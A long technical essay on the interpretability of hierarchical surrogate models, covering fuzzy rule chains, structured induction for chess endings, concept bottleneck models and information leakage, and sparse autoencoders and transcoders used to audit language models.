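Another part of the argument is that an intermediate variable is an extracted feature. In feature extraction, an algorithm combines many inputs into a few new variables before anyone builds a model. Designers of interpretable systems usually avoid this and select some of the original inputs instead, because the new variables rarely correspond to anything physical. An intermediate variable differs only in that rules compute it instead of a formula, so it is inconsistent to hold that feature extraction makes a system harder to interpret but a hierarchy makes it easier. The usual measures of interpretability don't reveal this inconsistency because they count rules and labels, regardless of what the variables stand for.

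A reader can understand a hierarchy one table at a time if each table makes sense on its own, with inputs and an output that correspond to real properties, and if its contribution to the whole is clear. Magdalena calls such a hierarchy "semantically decouplable" and calculates its interpretability by combining the scores of its tables.

Other researchers acknowledge the problem. Razak and colleagues list the meaning of intermediate variables among the challenges in measuring interpretability, and *Decomposing Conventional Fuzzy Logic Systems to Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems* lists improving it among the difficulties in converting a flat system. Yet *A Comprehensive Guideline to Design Interpretable Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems* (Razak, Garibaldi and Wagner, 2024) says hierarchies have shown potential to improve interpretability.

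### What a reader has to look up

Multiplying out the chain gives 81 rules, but a reader can follow the whole chain by reading 27. For example, to understand the rule about low y₁ and high y₂, the reader needs the three rules that make y₁ low and the two that make y₂ high. These five short rules replace six long ones, and the reader can use the same definitions to understand other rules. The difference grows with the number of inputs. A parallel chain with eight inputs has 63 rules, and multiplying them out gives 6,561.

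Following a single decision is even easier. With sharp labels, the reader finds one row in each of the three tables and does not need to know what y₁ means. The full expansion matters only to someone who wants to understand everything the system does and cannot remember the definitions.

Whether a reader can remember a definition depends on the table. The two tables below both define y₁ and contain the same number of each label. Each cell lists the results for low, medium and high x₂:

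| | An orderly table | A disorderly table |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ low | low, medium, high | high, medium, high |
| x₁ medium | medium, medium, high | medium, high, low |
| x₁ high | high, high, high | high, high, medium |

The phrase "the higher of x₁ and x₂" sums up the orderly table. Once readers have learned it, they can use y₁ in all nine rules of the next table. The disorderly table has no comparably short description, so readers have to memorise it or keep looking back. Magdalena's argument applies fully to chains of disorderly tables, but it is weaker for orderly ones, even if nobody had a word for y₁ beforehand.

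In a fuzzy chain that passes on a single number, substituting definitions can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the labels "low", "medium" and "high" of y₁ stand for 0, 1 and 2, and a case falls halfway between a rule that concludes "low" and one that concludes "high". The average is 1, so the next table receives "medium", which neither rule concluded. If that table outputs 10 for "medium" and 0 for "low" and "high", the chain's answer is 10, but a reader who substituted the definitions would expect 0. The builder can avoid this by using sharp labels or passing on the degree of each label, as Vlček does.

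### Checking directions without names

Some properties need no names at all. Suppose a chain predicts a patient's risk from blood pressure, cholesterol, age and smoking, and an auditor wants to confirm that an increase in any of them never lowers the predicted risk. An algorithm chose y₁ and y₂, and nobody knows what they mean. In the tables below, each cell lists the results for low, medium and high values of the table's second variable:

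| First variable | y₁ from blood pressure and cholesterol | y₂ from y₁ and age | Risk from y₂ and smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | low, low, medium | low, low, medium | low, medium, medium |
| Medium | low, medium, medium | low, medium, high | medium, medium, high |
| High | medium, high, high | medium, high, high | medium, high, high |

All three tables are monotone, meaning that the result never falls from left to right within a cell or from one row to the next. Raising any of the four inputs therefore never lowers the predicted risk.

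The check takes 12 comparisons between neighbouring entries in each table, or 36 in total. In the flat system, each of the four inputs has two one-step increases to check for each of the 27 settings of the other three, so the auditor would need 216 comparisons. With ten inputs, the tables require 108 comparisons and the flat system requires 393,660.

Now suppose that the entry for high y₁ and medium age is "low" instead of "high". For patients of medium age, y₂ then falls from medium to low when y₁ rises from medium to high. In the last table, this change leaves the predicted risk at medium for medium smokers but lowers it by one label for light and heavy smokers. According to the first table, y₁ is high when blood pressure is high and cholesterol is medium or high. So in four of the 81 combinations, the predicted risk is lower than it would be with medium instead of high blood pressure.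 The auditor has found these cases without naming y₁ or y₂.

A table can also look disorderly only because of the order of its labels. An algorithm such as HINT numbers the values of an intermediate variable arbitrarily, so the reader may have to reorder them to see the pattern. With three labels, the reader can try all six orders.

The same check works on fuzzy tables only if the fuzzy sets match what their labels suggest. Bodenhofer and Bauer (2005), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Variables*, study how labels such as "small", "medium" and "large" must correspond to their fuzzy sets. They point out that people understand much about such labels from their order, even without knowing the exact sets. In their fuller example, the labels keep their expected relationships if and only if three conditions hold: the sets are in the right order, no set's membership degree falls and then rises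 again, and the degrees add up to 1 for every value. With three labels, a rising value can then only move weight from lower labels to higher ones. If each rule ends in a constant and applies with a strength equal to the product of its degrees, as in the dyeing example, a monotone table gives a monotone output.

Monotone tables rarely arise by chance. Of the 19,683 ways to fill in a nine-cell table with three labels, only 175 have labels that never decrease across a row or down a column. A builder can require every table to be monotone, but if the network sometimes lowers the risk when blood pressure rises, the surrogate will hide the fault the auditor is looking for. The builder should require this only after testing the direction on the network itself.

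Other audit tasks still require knowing what the intermediate variables mean. Telling a patient that "y₂ was high" doesn't explain their high predicted risk. An auditor can't judge whether the rule for medium y₁ and high age is medically sensible, only whether it fits the neighbouring rules. If y₁ combined postcode and occupation, the chain might in effect use ethnic origin, and an auditor could miss this even if every table were monotone.

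### Letting experts choose the variables

Instead of looking for meaning in a finished chain, people can choose its intermediate variables at the start. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, describes a method for this that Shapiro and Tim Niblett developed as part of Donald Michie's research on expert systems at Edinburgh. Shapiro used it to model chess endings, not neural networks. In the harder of the two, White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, Black has a king and a rook, and White moves first. The task is to decide whether White wins in each of 209,718 positions. Structured induction works as follows:

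1. A chess expert lists the features that matter most. If a programmer can't code one of them directly, it becomes a subproblem with its own list of features, and so on.
2. Starting with the lowest subproblems, the expert supplies example positions, and ID3, a forerunner of C4.5, grows a decision tree from them.
3. The expert tests the tree on other positions, and adds examples or corrects features until it works.
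4. The subproblem receives a name and becomes a feature in the tree above it.

The experts split this ending by asking why White might not win. Because the pawn is about to promote, Black has to delay it, so most of the subproblems are kinds of delay, such as a check on White's king or a threat of checkmate by Black. Shapiro allowed at most seven features in each tree and tried to keep the code for a feature to one screen. When one feature grew to 55 lines, it became another subproblem.

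Shapiro also grew trees for the same task from the lowest-level features, without subproblems:

| | With subproblems | Without subproblems |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | 9 | 1 |
| Nodes | 108 | 95.6 on average |
| Features available to a tree | at most 7 | 36 |
| Training examples | 61 | 175 |

Even with names that chess players understood, the chain was slightly larger than the single tree, but people could check and correct it one part at a time. For each tree or feature, the program could print a question, such as whether White's king was in check, and the answer. A complete database of the ending later showed that 15 positions were still wrong, and Shapiro corrected them in two hours. Similar errors had previously taken about twenty times as long. Henry and Cohen, whose intermediate variables had no meaning, couldn't tell which table had caused a bad prediction.

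The subproblems also reduced the number of examples needed. Shapiro used the 61 examples to grow 66 trees without subproblems, and these trees classified an average of 72.1% of positions correctly, compared with 62% for always answering "White wins".

This work took a lot of expert time. The first version took four person-weeks and was right on 99.1% of positions. Another six weeks, with examples from the chess master Danny Kopec, reduced the errors from 1,918 to 15. The total comes to more than a week for each of the eight named intermediate variables, including time spent coding the features but not developing the software. The simpler ending, king and pawn against king, took about six weeks.

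A variable's meaning can change while its name stays the same. In the simpler ending, Shapiro had a complete database from the start and often changed a feature's definition to correct a single wrong answer, which made the features cumbersome and hard to understand. Someone building a surrogate would face the same temptation, because each small change to the definition of "family income" could raise fidelity while making the name less accurate.

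Even well-named tables can mislead a reader who looks at them separately. The tree for positions with White's king in check has an important-looking test for whether White can safely capture the rook. That test decided none of the 184,354 positions that reached the tree, because the top tree had already handled every position where White could do so. To find out which rows of a table matter, an auditor should run real cases through the whole chain and count how often each row applies.

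Shapiro rated the trees with subproblems as the easiest for people to understand and apply, but this was a judgement, not the result of a timed reading test. *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs* (Gaines, 1995) gives a reason to doubt that the intermediate variables were essential. Gaines rebuilt the nine subproblems with rules that state a default answer and list its exceptions, then removed the intermediate variables. The result still fitted in one diagram because a default covers many combinations at once, whereas a complete table needs a row for each.

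Gaines then had a program learn the same kind of rules directly from the features, without the subproblems. The main structure of the rules was largely the same, and most of the differences were in rare exceptions. Gaines concludes that the features already contained the experts' knowledge. In this case, naming good inputs may have mattered more than naming the intermediate variables. The builder of a surrogate can't choose the network's inputs, so if they are raw measurements, more of the meaning has to come from the intermediate variables.

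Experts may also lack suitable concepts. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) asked 13 chess grandmasters to divide a long winning line with two bishops and a queen on the board into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be made public. Michie and Hayes-Michie suggest that the difficulty awed the others. If a network has learned something that experts don't understand, the surrogate may have no named quantities to use.

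### Four tests of a learned variable

A program can also propose an intermediate variable and leave a person to name it. Michie and Hayes-Michie describe an example from CIGOL, a program by Stephen Muggleton. The user enters two chess positions that are illegal because the kings stand diagonally next to each other. In one, the kings are on ranks 4 and 5, and in the other on ranks 5 and 6. CIGOL puts these two pairs of numbers into a new relation, which it labels p39, and prompts the user for a name, and the user types "adjacent".

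At that point, p39 is true only of the pairs (4, 5) and (5, 6), but anyone relying on the name would expect it to be true of (5, 4) and (1, 2) too. The user chose a name that describes what the relation should become. Later examples might make the name accurate, but an auditor receives a finished surrogate and needs to know whether its names are already accurate. Four tests can help, starting with the one that takes the least work.

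One test is whether the variable has a short definition. The builder describes when the variable takes each value, and another person tries to fill in the table from the description alone. The variable passes if the description is much shorter than the table and the two tables match, because the reader can then remember the description instead of the table. "The higher of x₁ and x₂" passes, and so would the counts of ones in HINT's chain for MONK2. A variable deep in a chain needs a description in terms of the original inputs, because otherwise its definition will refer only to other unnamed variables.

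**Do experts independently choose the same names?** Each expert sees the tables and some cases where each variable is high or low, then names the variables without seeing anyone else's answers. Because two experts may use different words for the same idea, a third person tries to match one expert's names to the other's. With five variables, someone who guesses will on average match one, and will match all five once in 120 attempts. The builder should also include tables with shuffled entries. If the experts confidently name those too, their other names are weak evidence.

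Researchers have tried only a weaker form of this test on chained rules. Muggleton reports in *Duce, an Oracle-Based Approach to Constructive Induction* that the concepts the program Duce proposed for Shapiro's harder ending were meaningful to the chess expert Ivan Bratko. An expert on nerve fibres recognised the variables that HINT had found. In both cases, one expert judged whether the variables made sense, which is an easier test than whether two experts give a variable the same name. Duce is also interactive, so a person had influenced the structure it produced before Bratko judged it.

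**Can people predict the variable from its name?** New participants see only the name and a set of cases, and say whether the variable is low, medium or high in each. They have to score higher than someone who always gives the most common answer. If 60% of cases are "medium" and participants get 80% right, they make half as many errors as that guess would. The cases should include unusual combinations of inputs, where a name like "adjacent" is most likely to fail. The builder can then feed the participants' answers into the next table in place of the computed values. If the final outputs hardly change, the name captures what the rest of the chain uses, whereas a large change means the variable carries information that its name leaves out. This test comes closest to what an auditor does with a name, but apparently nobody has run it on chained rules.

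To check whether a variable reappears, the builder fits the chain again with different queries or starting values, then compares the old and new variables on the same cases, trying every order of the labels. If y₁ is different each time, its name describes one run of the fitting algorithm, not the network. Retraining the network as well tests whether networks trained on this task tend to compute the same thing. An auditor of one particular network needs only the first comparison.

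The closest evidence comes from HINT, which recovered two expert hierarchies almost exactly, but only from data that those hierarchies had generated. Flat trees can be less stable. By changing ID3's settings, Shapiro obtained 50 trees that differed in size but all classified every position in the harder ending correctly. A variable that reappears may still mean nothing to a reader. For example, a variable that packs two inputs into a single number, such as 10x₁ + x₂, could reappear after every refit and still fail the other three tests.

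## Training intermediate variables to match named quantities

A builder can choose named quantities first and train the intermediate variables to match them, instead of looking for names after an algorithm has found the variables. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to deep networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model first predicts "concepts", which are quantities that people have labelled in the training data, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. To grade arthritis in a knee x-ray, for example, it predicts ten things that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and calculates the grade from those values.

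A concept bottleneck model normally models data. A builder can turn it into a surrogate by training its second stage on the outputs of the network under audit instead of the true labels. With images, the first stage is still an unreadable neural network, so only the second stage becomes readable. With measurements such as age and income, both stages can be rule tables, connected by intermediate variables that are named quantities.

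### Separate and joint training

If g is the first stage and f the second, the model's answer to an input x is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two stages:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts from the inputs, and f learns to predict the answer from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** g learns as before, and f then learns to predict the answer from g's predictions.
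- **Joint:** both stages learn at once, minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. A small λ puts the answer first.

They used 36,369 data points from knee x-rays, graded from 0 to 3, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The x-ray figures below are root mean squared errors, and the bird figures are shares of wrong answers:

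| Training | Error in x-ray grade | Error in x-ray concepts | Error in bird species | Error in bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The ordinary network does not predict concepts directly, so its concept errors come from linear formulas fitted to its hidden units after training. These errors are much larger than the other concept errors, which suggests that a surrogate should learn to predict the named quantities from the inputs rather than recover them from the finished network.

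The bird results make the method look somewhat better than it is. Because the attribute labels were unreliable, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, all crows were labeled as having black wings. The labels therefore depend only on the species, which is what the model has to predict.

The main attraction of the design is that people can intervene on the concepts. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a blemish for a bone spur can correct that value and have the second stage recalculate the grade. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two of the ten x-ray concepts with their true values, the error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independently trained model had the lowest error, because its second stage had learned from true values. A joint model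 with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true concepts, so its second stage must have been relying on something other than the concepts' meanings.

### A rule table on top of named concepts

With yes-or-no concepts, the second stage can be a rule table, but naming the concepts does not prevent rule explosion. A complete table for the 112 bird attributes would have 2¹¹² rows, so the builder still needs intermediate tables, or rules that leave out some concepts.

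*CLMN* (2025), which describes a concept model for language, gives an example of a fuzzy rule of this kind: something is an apple if it is round and not red, or if it is crisp. Suppose "red" scores 0.2, "round" 0.9 and "crisp" 0.3, and that "and" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" the larger. "Not red" then scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so "round and not red" and "apple" both score 0.8. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) mentions earlier concept models that learn such soft rules or decision trees.

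A correct rule does not help much if the first stage makes mistakes. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) trained concept models to check computer-generated images of completed Sudoku boards. The concepts are the 27 constraints (each row, column and block must contain every digit once). A single rule counts a board as valid if all 27 hold. With sharp images, the first stage judged 97.5% of the constraints correctly, but 25.4% of boards had at least one misjudged constraint. With blurred images, it judged 92.3% correctly, and 58.7% of boards had at least one misjudged constraint.

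A tree can also show whether the second stage uses a concept as its name suggests. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes growing one tree from true yes-or-no concepts and another from predicted probabilities. The two are hard to compare because, even if both split on the same concept first, different thresholds can send different cases down each branch and so change everything below. The second tree can still be informative by itself. A yes-or-no concept can split the cases only once on any path, so if a path tests whether the score for "large" is above 0.2 and later whether it is above 0.8, the tree is using more than whether the object is large.

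### How a score can carry more than its name

Leakage is the information that a predicted concept carries beyond what the true concept carries. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) measures it using two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about y in bits, so two equally likely classes have an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information I(c, y) is the number of bits by which knowing c reduces that uncertainty.

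If cᵢ is a true concept, ĉᵢ the model's prediction of it, and y the true answer, the concepts-task leakage of that concept is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ, y)/H(y)).

This is positive when the prediction tells more about the answer than the true concept does. If it tells less, the score is zero, because the model has merely learned the concept badly. The interconcept leakage between two concepts is

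ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))),

which is positive when two predictions tell more about each other than the true concepts do. Averaging over concepts, or over pairs of concepts, gives a score for the whole model.

Suppose half the photographs show crows and half show gulls, and the concept is "has a beak", which is true of every bird. The model gives crows a score of 0.6 and gulls a score of 0.9:

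| | Crows | Gulls | Information about the species |
|---|---|---|---|
| True concept | yes | yes | 0 bits |
| Predicted score | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 bit |
| Score rounded to yes or no | yes | yes | 0 bits |

The true concept gives no information about the species, but the score identifies it every time, so CTL = 1/1 − 0/1 = 1, the highest possible value. The usual check would miss this, because every score is above 0.5 and concept accuracy is therefore 100%. The second stage needs only the rule that a score above 0.75 means a gull. If someone sets each score to 1 because the bird has a beak, the second stage classifies every crow as a gull and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

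Joint training favours this behaviour. If the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct value, scores of 0.6 and 0.9 add an average of 0.31 to the concept loss compared with a perfect score of 1. Identifying the species instead of guessing reduces the task loss by 0.69. The leak therefore lowers the total loss whenever λ is below about 2.2. Raising λ makes the leak smaller but does not remove it. Scores of 0.98 and 0.99 add only 0.015 to the concept loss, so leaking still lowers the total loss for any λ up to about 45, provided that the second stage can distinguish such close scores.

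Experiments have produced the same effect. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a test on data whose concepts were deliberately uninformative about the class. A model with graded scores was still highly accurate, but accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, when the scores were restricted to yes or no. In an example from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), the task is to decide whether a digit is even, the concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the data contain no 4s or 5s. Both concepts are false for every image, but their graded scores still help predict whether the digit is even.

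A fuzzy chain can leak in the same way behind a label such as "medium". This follows from how the tables work. Suppose the labels "low", "medium" and "high" of y₁ are centred on 0, 1 and 2, and the first table outputs 0.9 for half the cases and 1.1 for the other half. Both numbers are "medium" to degree 0.9, so a reader would call every case medium. But if the next table outputs 0, 10 and 20 for the three labels, the two groups receive 9 and 11, and a cut-off at 10 gives them opposite answers. A reader who sees only the label can predict the answer no better than chance, even though the number determines it completely. Passing on the degree of each label, as Vlček does to keep a chain exactly equal to its flat system, does not prevent this, because the degrees still distinguish the group that is slightly "low" from the one that is slightly "high".

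### What makes a model leak

Measures of accuracy can miss even severe leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of coloured shapes, with six concepts and 12 classes. Both models predicted essentially every concept and class correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model stayed as accurate as before, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. Their training differed only in λ, which was 0.1 for the first model and 0.01 for the second.

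Across eight data sets, CTL's correlation with the accuracy that models lost in this way ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. ICL's correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.86, but three of the eight results were not statistically significant. An older measure, which requires training extra networks to predict one concept from another, had correlations from −0.06 to 0.82 and gave positive scores to models that could not leak.

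Parisini and colleagues identify four causes of leakage:

- λ is too small. Leakage fell as λ rose, but it levelled off above zero, and a very large λ made training less reliable.
- The scores can express more than the concept. Unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities, and both can carry more than yes or no.
- The list of concepts is incomplete. When the researchers removed some of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.
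- The second stage is too simple for the task. When they used a linear formula for an answer that depended on combinations of concepts, leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons.

The last cause matters most for readable surrogates. A strict limit on the size of the second table may cause the intermediate variables to encode the complexity that the table cannot hold, and the reader cannot see it there. The surrogate would then meet the size limit because its variables no longer mean what their names suggest. A builder can check for this by first fitting the second table using the true concept values as inputs. If a small table predicts poorly and a large one predicts well, the small table is too simple. If even a large table predicts poorly, the list of concepts is incomplete.

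Spreading the concepts over several small decisions may make leakage harder. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) considers concepts that are random combinations of an image's d internal features. With a single layer of concepts, a number proportional to d is enough to recover the classes, even though the concepts mean nothing. In a hierarchy with m decision points, each decision point needs that many concepts, so the total is m times larger. This favours chains of small decisions, but the proof covers only random concepts, and joint training can produce concepts that each leak far more information.

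### What happens when people correct the concepts

Skirzyński and colleagues measured leakage and tested interventions on images of two types of fictional robots, which differ in features such as foot shape. They compared the standard model with CEM, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score; ProbCBM, which represents each concept by a probability distribution; and ECBM, which learns to detect concepts and predict the answer together. An ordinary network was right 88% of the time.

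The table shows each model's leakage, measured in one training run with an incomplete list of concepts, and its accuracy before and after correction. The corrections replaced all the concepts of every robot whose classification seemed likely to change:

| Model | CTL | ICL | Exact list of concepts | Incomplete list | List written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.052 | 0.012 | 84.5% → 92.0% | 77.6% → 85.7% | 72.7% → 64.1% |
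| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | 84.2% → 89.2% | 85.8% → 87.6% | 85.3% → 85.2% |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | 86.8% → 90.2% | 86.1% → 86.1% | 83.0% → 68.7% |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | 87.3% → 91.0% | 74.0% → 84.3% | 84.5% → 70.5% |

ECBM's close-to-zero leakage is misleading because, before any correction, the model predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Hiding extra information in the concepts would therefore do little to improve its predictions. A low leakage score is informative only if the model predicts the answer through its concepts.

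The incomplete list named only six of the ten foot shapes. For the 40% of test robots with one of the other four, all the foot concepts were false, so correcting the concepts could not identify the foot shape. After correction, the standard model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

With automatically chosen concepts, the true values made most models worse. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each of the model's own scores to yes or no, which removes the grading without correcting any errors. With the list written by a language model, rounding lowered the standard model's accuracy on the affected robots by 7.8 percentage points, exactly as much as supplying the true values did, so the drop came from losing the grading. With the exact and incomplete lists, rounding did not change the standard model's accuracy. Its scores contained a little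 extra information, as the CTL of 0.052 shows, but its second stage did not depend on it.

The rounding test suits chained surrogates because it needs no human annotations. The builder replaces each intermediate variable with the centre of its strongest label, so that 0.9 and 1.1 both become 1, and counts how many final answers change. Each change means that a reader who followed the labels would have predicted the wrong answer, though some changes are harmless because a value halfway between "low" and "medium" must be rounded to one or the other.

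Skirzyński and colleagues found a similar pattern in two sets of real images. For skin lesions, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% when clinicians had labelled the concepts, but lowered it from 69.7% to 68.8% when a program had labelled them. For 25 bird species, the same correction raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% with human labels and lowered it from 84.8% to 44.5% with automatic ones. The bird figures come from a single training run, with the unreliable labels that Koh and colleagues had smoothed by majority vote. Before any correction, the automatic concepts predicted bird species far more accurately, so a builder who looked only at accuracy would have chosen them.

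The benefit of corrections also depends on who makes them. On the robots, a simulated expert and a language model each identified about 80% of the concepts correctly. In the standard model, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible improvement, while the language model's achieved 11%. The language model's corrections helped less because it did no better than chance at identifying whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

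### The dispute over useful leakage

Critics argue that leakage defeats the purpose of naming the variables. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode this in the score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information the score carries about spread.

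This can happen even when the model predicts the concept well. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes the problem to training that makes the concept predictable from its representation but does not stop the representation from containing other information. It proposes also training in the opposite direction, so that the concept predicts the representation. In the beak example, this would penalise the difference between 0.6 and 0.9, since "has a beak" is the same for both species.

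Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that a real list of concepts is almost never complete, so a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. With 22 of the 112 bird attributes, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed numbers identified 73.3%, predicted the concepts about equally well, and benefited from corrections. It also seemed to use the concepts in much the same way. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most important inputs for a species, compared with 4.5 for two independently trained models with different random starting values.

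According to Espinosa Zarlenga, leakage is benign under two conditions. The unnamed part must contain everything about the answer that the concepts leave out (sufficiency), and what each concept contributes must stay in the part that a correction changes (localisation). The builder encourages this by adding a loss that measures the model's error after all the concepts have been set to their true values. Without this loss, the hybrid shared only 2.0 of its top five inputs with the independent model. The practical argument is that a partial explanation is more useful when the model it explains is accurate.

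The strongest reply is *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote. It proves that correcting the concepts can increase the error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as nearly as one likes. For example, suppose an unnamed number records that the model has misread a concept, and the second stage has learned to reverse the concept whenever that number indicates a misreading. If a person corrects the concept, the number still indicates a misreading, so the second stage reverses the correct value.

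People also rarely correct every attribute. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 sets of 50 bird attributes and corrected the attributes one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 reduced the average error slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the error rose above its starting level at some point. Adding a penalty for any correction that increases the error reduced this share to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. Both shares count increases of any size. The largest increase in each model averaged 0.0054 without the penalty and 0.0004 with it. Models trained with neither the loss nor the penalty ended up 0.0198 worse after all 50 corrections.

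*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that extra information about the answer can be useful if the builder controls it, but that a concept that carries information about other concepts is always undesirable.

The argument for allowing leakage is convincing for a predictive model but weaker for a surrogate. An auditor already has an accurate model, the network, and wants the surrogate only to read it. If a chain of variables that carry only what their names describe matches the network on just half of the inputs, the auditor has learned that these names do not account for the network's behaviour. A leaky chain with higher fidelity would hide this. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* recommends using leakage as a diagnostic, because the list of concepts may be wrong if graded scores predict the answer better than yes-or-no values. The builder of a surrogate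 can fit both versions and report the difference in fidelity.

### The cost of keeping variables true to their names

The safest combination is independent training with discrete values. In a surrogate, people's labels train the first stage and the network's answers train only the second, so training does not push the first stage to encode those answers. The same is true of sequential training, but there the first stage's graded scores can still carry accidental information, such as how clear a photograph is, and a second stage trained on those scores can learn to use it.

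The loss of accuracy depends on how complete the concepts are. With all 112 bird attributes, the independent model had an error of 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model. With 22 attributes, the independent model was almost 26 percentage points less accurate than the hybrid. On the x-rays, where the concepts are the ones radiologists use to assign the grade, even the independent model did slightly better than the ordinary network.

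Discrete values also discard uncertainty, because a score of 0.51 becomes a yes. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* describes a partial solution of running the first stage several times with some of its units randomly switched off, rounding each result to yes or no, and averaging the final predictions. This improved accuracy on ambiguous cases without reintroducing the leak. In a chain, the builder can instead use more labels. Giving one intermediate variable five labels instead of three increases the next table from 9 rows to 15.

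Another option is to keep the graded scores but penalise the information they carry about the input while preserving the information they carry about the answer, as Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) do in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*. They report better accuracy and more reliable interventions across six kinds of concept model and three benchmarks, with no extra labels. But in the beak example, the leaked bit is information about the answer, so this penalty alone would not tend to remove it.

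Labelling can be a bigger drawback than any loss of accuracy. Someone has to judge every concept in every training case, which comes to 363,690 judgements for the ten x-ray concepts and almost 3.7 million for the full list of 312 attributes in the bird data. Good concepts can reduce the number of cases needed. Koh and colleagues' sequential model matched the ordinary network on x-rays with about a quarter of the data. Some quantities need no labelling. If the inputs include wages and benefits, the builder can calculate family income from its definition, and a variable calculated this way cannot leak.

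If the named variables still leave out too much, the builder can add a remainder, an intermediate variable explicitly marked as unnamed. A final table with two named variables of three labels each has 9 rows, and adding a two-valued remainder increases this to 18. The auditor can switch the remainder in each case and count how often the answer changes. A two-valued remainder can carry at most 1 bit per case, unlike the 500 unrestricted numbers in Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid. However, it makes interventions less reliable. Koh and colleagues warn that any such side channel may also carry information about a named concept, and that information stays in place when someone corrects the concept.

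## Using features found inside large networks as intermediate variables

Concept models can grade knee x-rays from named quantities because radiologists already had a list of them. Nobody has such a list for a language model, which may need a variable for almost anything people write about. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, have therefore used an algorithm to find intermediate variables inside the network and named them afterwards. One such collection has 30 million variables.

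### Learning features from a network's activity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to the numbers in these lists. Attention layers carry information from one token's list to another's, while MLP layers, which are small feedforward networks, work on each list separately. The units of the MLP layers, called neurons, are the obvious candidates for intermediate variables, but many of them are active in unrelated contexts. This may be because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over several of them.

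A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again by describing each list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, write this sum as

x = Σ fⱼ(x)dⱼ + error,

where x is the network's activity for one token, dⱼ is a fixed pattern belonging to feature j, and fⱼ(x) is how active that feature is, which is never negative. Training makes the error small, while a penalty on active features keeps most of them at zero.

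For example, suppose two neurons have activities of 3 and 4, and the dictionary contains the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features can reproduce the activity together at strengths 3 and 4, for a total of 7, while the third can do it alone at strength 5. A penalty on total strength therefore favours the third. The procedure uses no human concepts, so these are learned features, and whether they mean anything is a separate question.

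A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a cross-layer version, in which a feature computed at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest dictionaries had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. On average, 88 features were active per token in the research model and 235 in Haiku.

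### The replacement model and its fidelity

Replacing all the MLP outputs with the transcoder's outputs gives a "replacement model". This is a surrogate for only part of the network, since it keeps the original attention layers. In the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. That is far better than guessing from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, but an auditor would still be reading a model that chooses a different token on half of the test prompts.

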